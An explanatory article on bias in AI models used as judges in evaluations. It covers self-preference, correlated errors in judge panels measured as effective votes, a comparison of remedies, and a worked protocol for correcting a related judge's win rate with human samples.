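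Accurate contestants tend both to resemble an accurate judge and to deserve higher marks. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but remained significant for all nine judges. The control is imperfect because it uses accuracy on the multiple-choice version, which may differ from accuracy in free text. The researchers also note that the correlation does not prove that similarity causes higher marks. Testing this would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

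The bias probably arises because a judge without an answer key accepts the mistakes it would make itself. A judge from a different developer is therefore not necessarily independent of the contestants, and this problem may grow. Across 130 models sorted by accuracy, models from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) offers a hint of the same problem on questions of character. The 25 models answered questionnaires about their own behaviour and then responded to ordinary user requests. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between them rated all 2,500 responses, but none rated a model from its own developer. A sample of 300 responses was also rated by 151 people.

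One of the five traits was responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Noise in the human ratings and the questionnaire explains part of the gap, but correcting for it raises the human figure only to 0.26. The judges and the models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant looks like that differs somewhat from people's. Contreras calls this suggestive. The gap appeared on one of the five traits and was only just significant (p = 0.04) before any correction for testing several traits.

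### How many votes a panel contains

Using a panel of judges reduces the influence of any one of them. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at Cohere, an AI company, made the early case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They used three small models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did on three sets of factual questions (on one set, kappa was 0.763 against 0.627) and cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. The panel's errors in scoring different models had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the highest of any single judge.

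The prompt used in that comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. Another problem is that all three models on the panel came from the same model families as some of the contestants, while the Mistral contestants had no model from their family on the panel.

Averaging the verdicts of several judges dilutes favouritism that only one of them shows. If one judge in three adds nine points to the win rate of a related model and the others add nothing, the panel's average is three points too high. But if all three add nine points to the win rate of a model that writes long answers, the average is nine points too high. A panel therefore helps less when its judges share the same errors.

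Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this as an effective number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges from seven model families labelled whether one sentence followed from the other in 1,000 pairs, each of which 100 people had also labelled. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

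The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but identifying that member requires an answer key. Keeping only one judge per model family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9. Kohli found that judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families.

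Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, which made the 21 configurations equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still did better than any of its members. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were equivalent to about two independent votes on tasks like Kohli's. It also found that replacing one or two members of a small panel could make it more varied and 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The best changes replaced strong judges that repeated each other's votes with mediocre ones.

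The strongest current models make especially similar errors as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with a known winner. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges counted as only 1.41 effective votes despite coming from three developers. Adding five small open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. The mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three strong judges on this dataset (91.5% against 93.3%), but more accurate on a set of safety comparisons (71.3% against 68.0%).

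Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges voted on 100 pairs. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result (z = 2.03), while treating each pair as one observation did not (z = 1.52). The choice of method changed the conclusion in up to 28% of their comparisons.

None of these figures measures favouritism. A panel with 1.4 effective votes can still dilute a preference that only one member has, and the members of a panel with four effective votes can all favour the same kind of answer.

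### Basing the verdict on something else

A program that grades by running code or comparing a number with the right answer can't favor its own model family, because it has none. Showing the right answer to a judge model protects less against bias, because the judge still decides whether a contestant's answer matches it. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports no significant self-preference when judges could see reference answers. But Verga and colleagues also showed their judges reference answers, and on Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions, each model they scored still got its most inflated score from itself.

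Another option is to have the judge answer the question first. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) includes an instruction to solve the question independently before comparing the answers. In Zhou's experiments, such an instruction was not enough, and the judge had to commit to its own answer first.

For open-ended work, the remaining standard is human judgment. Evaluators can have people grade a sample and use those grades to correct the judge's figures on the rest. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when the judge is no more capable than the model under test, no correction method can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half.

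Evaluators can also use labels to calibrate the judge or choose how to combine votes. Contextual calibration was the only remedy that clearly reduced the judge's error bias in the preference leakage experiments. Choosing how to combine votes has helped less. When Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose between four voting rules, accuracy on the selected pairs rose by 0.12 points, which could have been chance. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the score of Kohli's panel from 72.0% to 72.2%. A small set of labels is probably more useful for measuring the judge's bias.

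### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Where researchers tested it | Effect | What it leaves untouched | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two words for synonyms | Judge compares its own answer with a rival's | 3 to 7 points more correct verdicts when its own answer is wrong, for four judges | Agreement with its own beliefs | One rewrite per answer; some judges lose accuracy |
| Judge paraphrases the rival's answer | Same | Self-preference rises | Beliefs, which then decide the verdict | One rewrite per answer |
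| Compare on five qualities | Judge compares its own answer with one of similar quality | 31.5% less self-preference on average, mostly from one model | Most of the bias in the other three models | A longer prompt |
| Unrelated judge | Nine judges mark 39 models | Removes self-preference by definition | Preference for models with similar mistakes | Access to another capable model |
| Panel of different families | Contestants include the judges' relatives | Error spread of 2.2 points, against 6.1 for the worst single judge | Errors and tastes the members share | Several verdicts per answer, though small judges are cheap |
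| Reference answer shown to the judge | Factual questions | Mixed | The judge's reading of the match | Someone must write the references |
| Judge commits to an answer first | Model judges its own maths answers | Wrong answers accepted fall from 71.9% to 1.2% | Tasks the judge can't solve; open-ended writing | One extra solution per question |
| Contextual calibration | Judge compares a GPT-related answer with another | Error bias falls from 17.8 to 7.3 points | Bias that differs from the calibration set | Labelled comparisons of the same kind |

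Round-robin tournaments are missing from the table because they do not reduce favouritism.

### A protocol for a team that must use a related judge

Suppose a laboratory wants to compare its new model, A, with a rival's model, B, on 2,000 open-ended requests, and only a model related to A is capable enough to judge all the responses. Before the comparison, the laboratory should choose requests that A did not see in training, and a judge that neither generated A's training data nor supplied its reward. It should also decide what result would count as a win.

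Programs should check whatever they can, such as length limits or whether code works. The judge then compares the remaining answers with the models' names removed, in a fresh conversation and in both orders. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends declaring a tie or asking a person when the verdict changes with the order. This advice is sensible, but the paper does not present it as a tested remedy. Cases where the verdict changes are mostly close calls, so they cannot be used as a random sample.

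The laboratory next draws 400 requests at random. Several people compare the two answers to each request without knowing which model wrote which, and an outside judge does the same. For confidential material, the outside judge can be an open-weight model. Goel's similarity score, calculated on a public multiple-choice test, can help the laboratory pick a judge that does not share too many of A's mistakes. Nobody has yet shown that choosing a judge this way reduces the bias.

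Suppose, ignoring ties, that the related judge prefers A on 58% of all 2,000 requests. On the 400 in the sample, the related judge prefers A on 57%, the outside judge on 51% and people on 52%. The related judge's estimated bias is therefore 57 − 52 = 5 points, and the corrected win rate for all requests is 58 − 5 = 53%. The outside judge's result is only 1 point from the human result, which suggests that most of the gap between the two judges is the related judge's error.

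The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they disagree on 25% of the sample,

standard error of the bias = √((0.25 − 0.05²) / 400) ≈ 0.025

The bias is therefore between about 0 and 10 points. The corrected win rate has about the same standard error, so it lies between roughly 48% and 58%, and the laboratory cannot claim that A is better. The 400 human verdicts alone would have given almost the same precision. If the judge disagreed with people on only 10% of requests, the standard error of the corrected win rate would fall to 1.8 points, as if the laboratory had collected about 780 human verdicts, which is close to the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved.

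With more contestants, the laboratory needs to estimate the judge's bias separately for each one, or at least for models related to the judge and for unrelated models. Subtracting the same five points from every contestant would leave a biased ranking unchanged. Each estimate also applies only to the task used to make it, since the same judge can be lenient on code and strict on medical advice.

Tests for rare failures need a different sample, made up of every transcript the judge flags and a random selection of those it passes. Suppose a related judge flags 180 of 10,000 transcripts as harmful. People read all 180 and confirm 150, then read 500 of the other 9,820 at random and find five more harmful ones. That suggests about 98 missed cases and a true rate of 2.5%, compared with the judge's 1.8%. With only five cases to extrapolate from, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 3.8%.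 If the limit for release is 2%, the laboratory needs to read more of the transcripts the judge passed.

The published report should name the judge and its version, and state how it is related to each contestant, including through training data and rewards. It should give the judge's instructions, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, and the results from the outside judge. Readers also need the size of the human sample, how the laboratory drew it, how often the people agreed with one another, and the win rate before and after correction. If the laboratory can release the answers and verdicts, others can repeat the comparison with their own judge.
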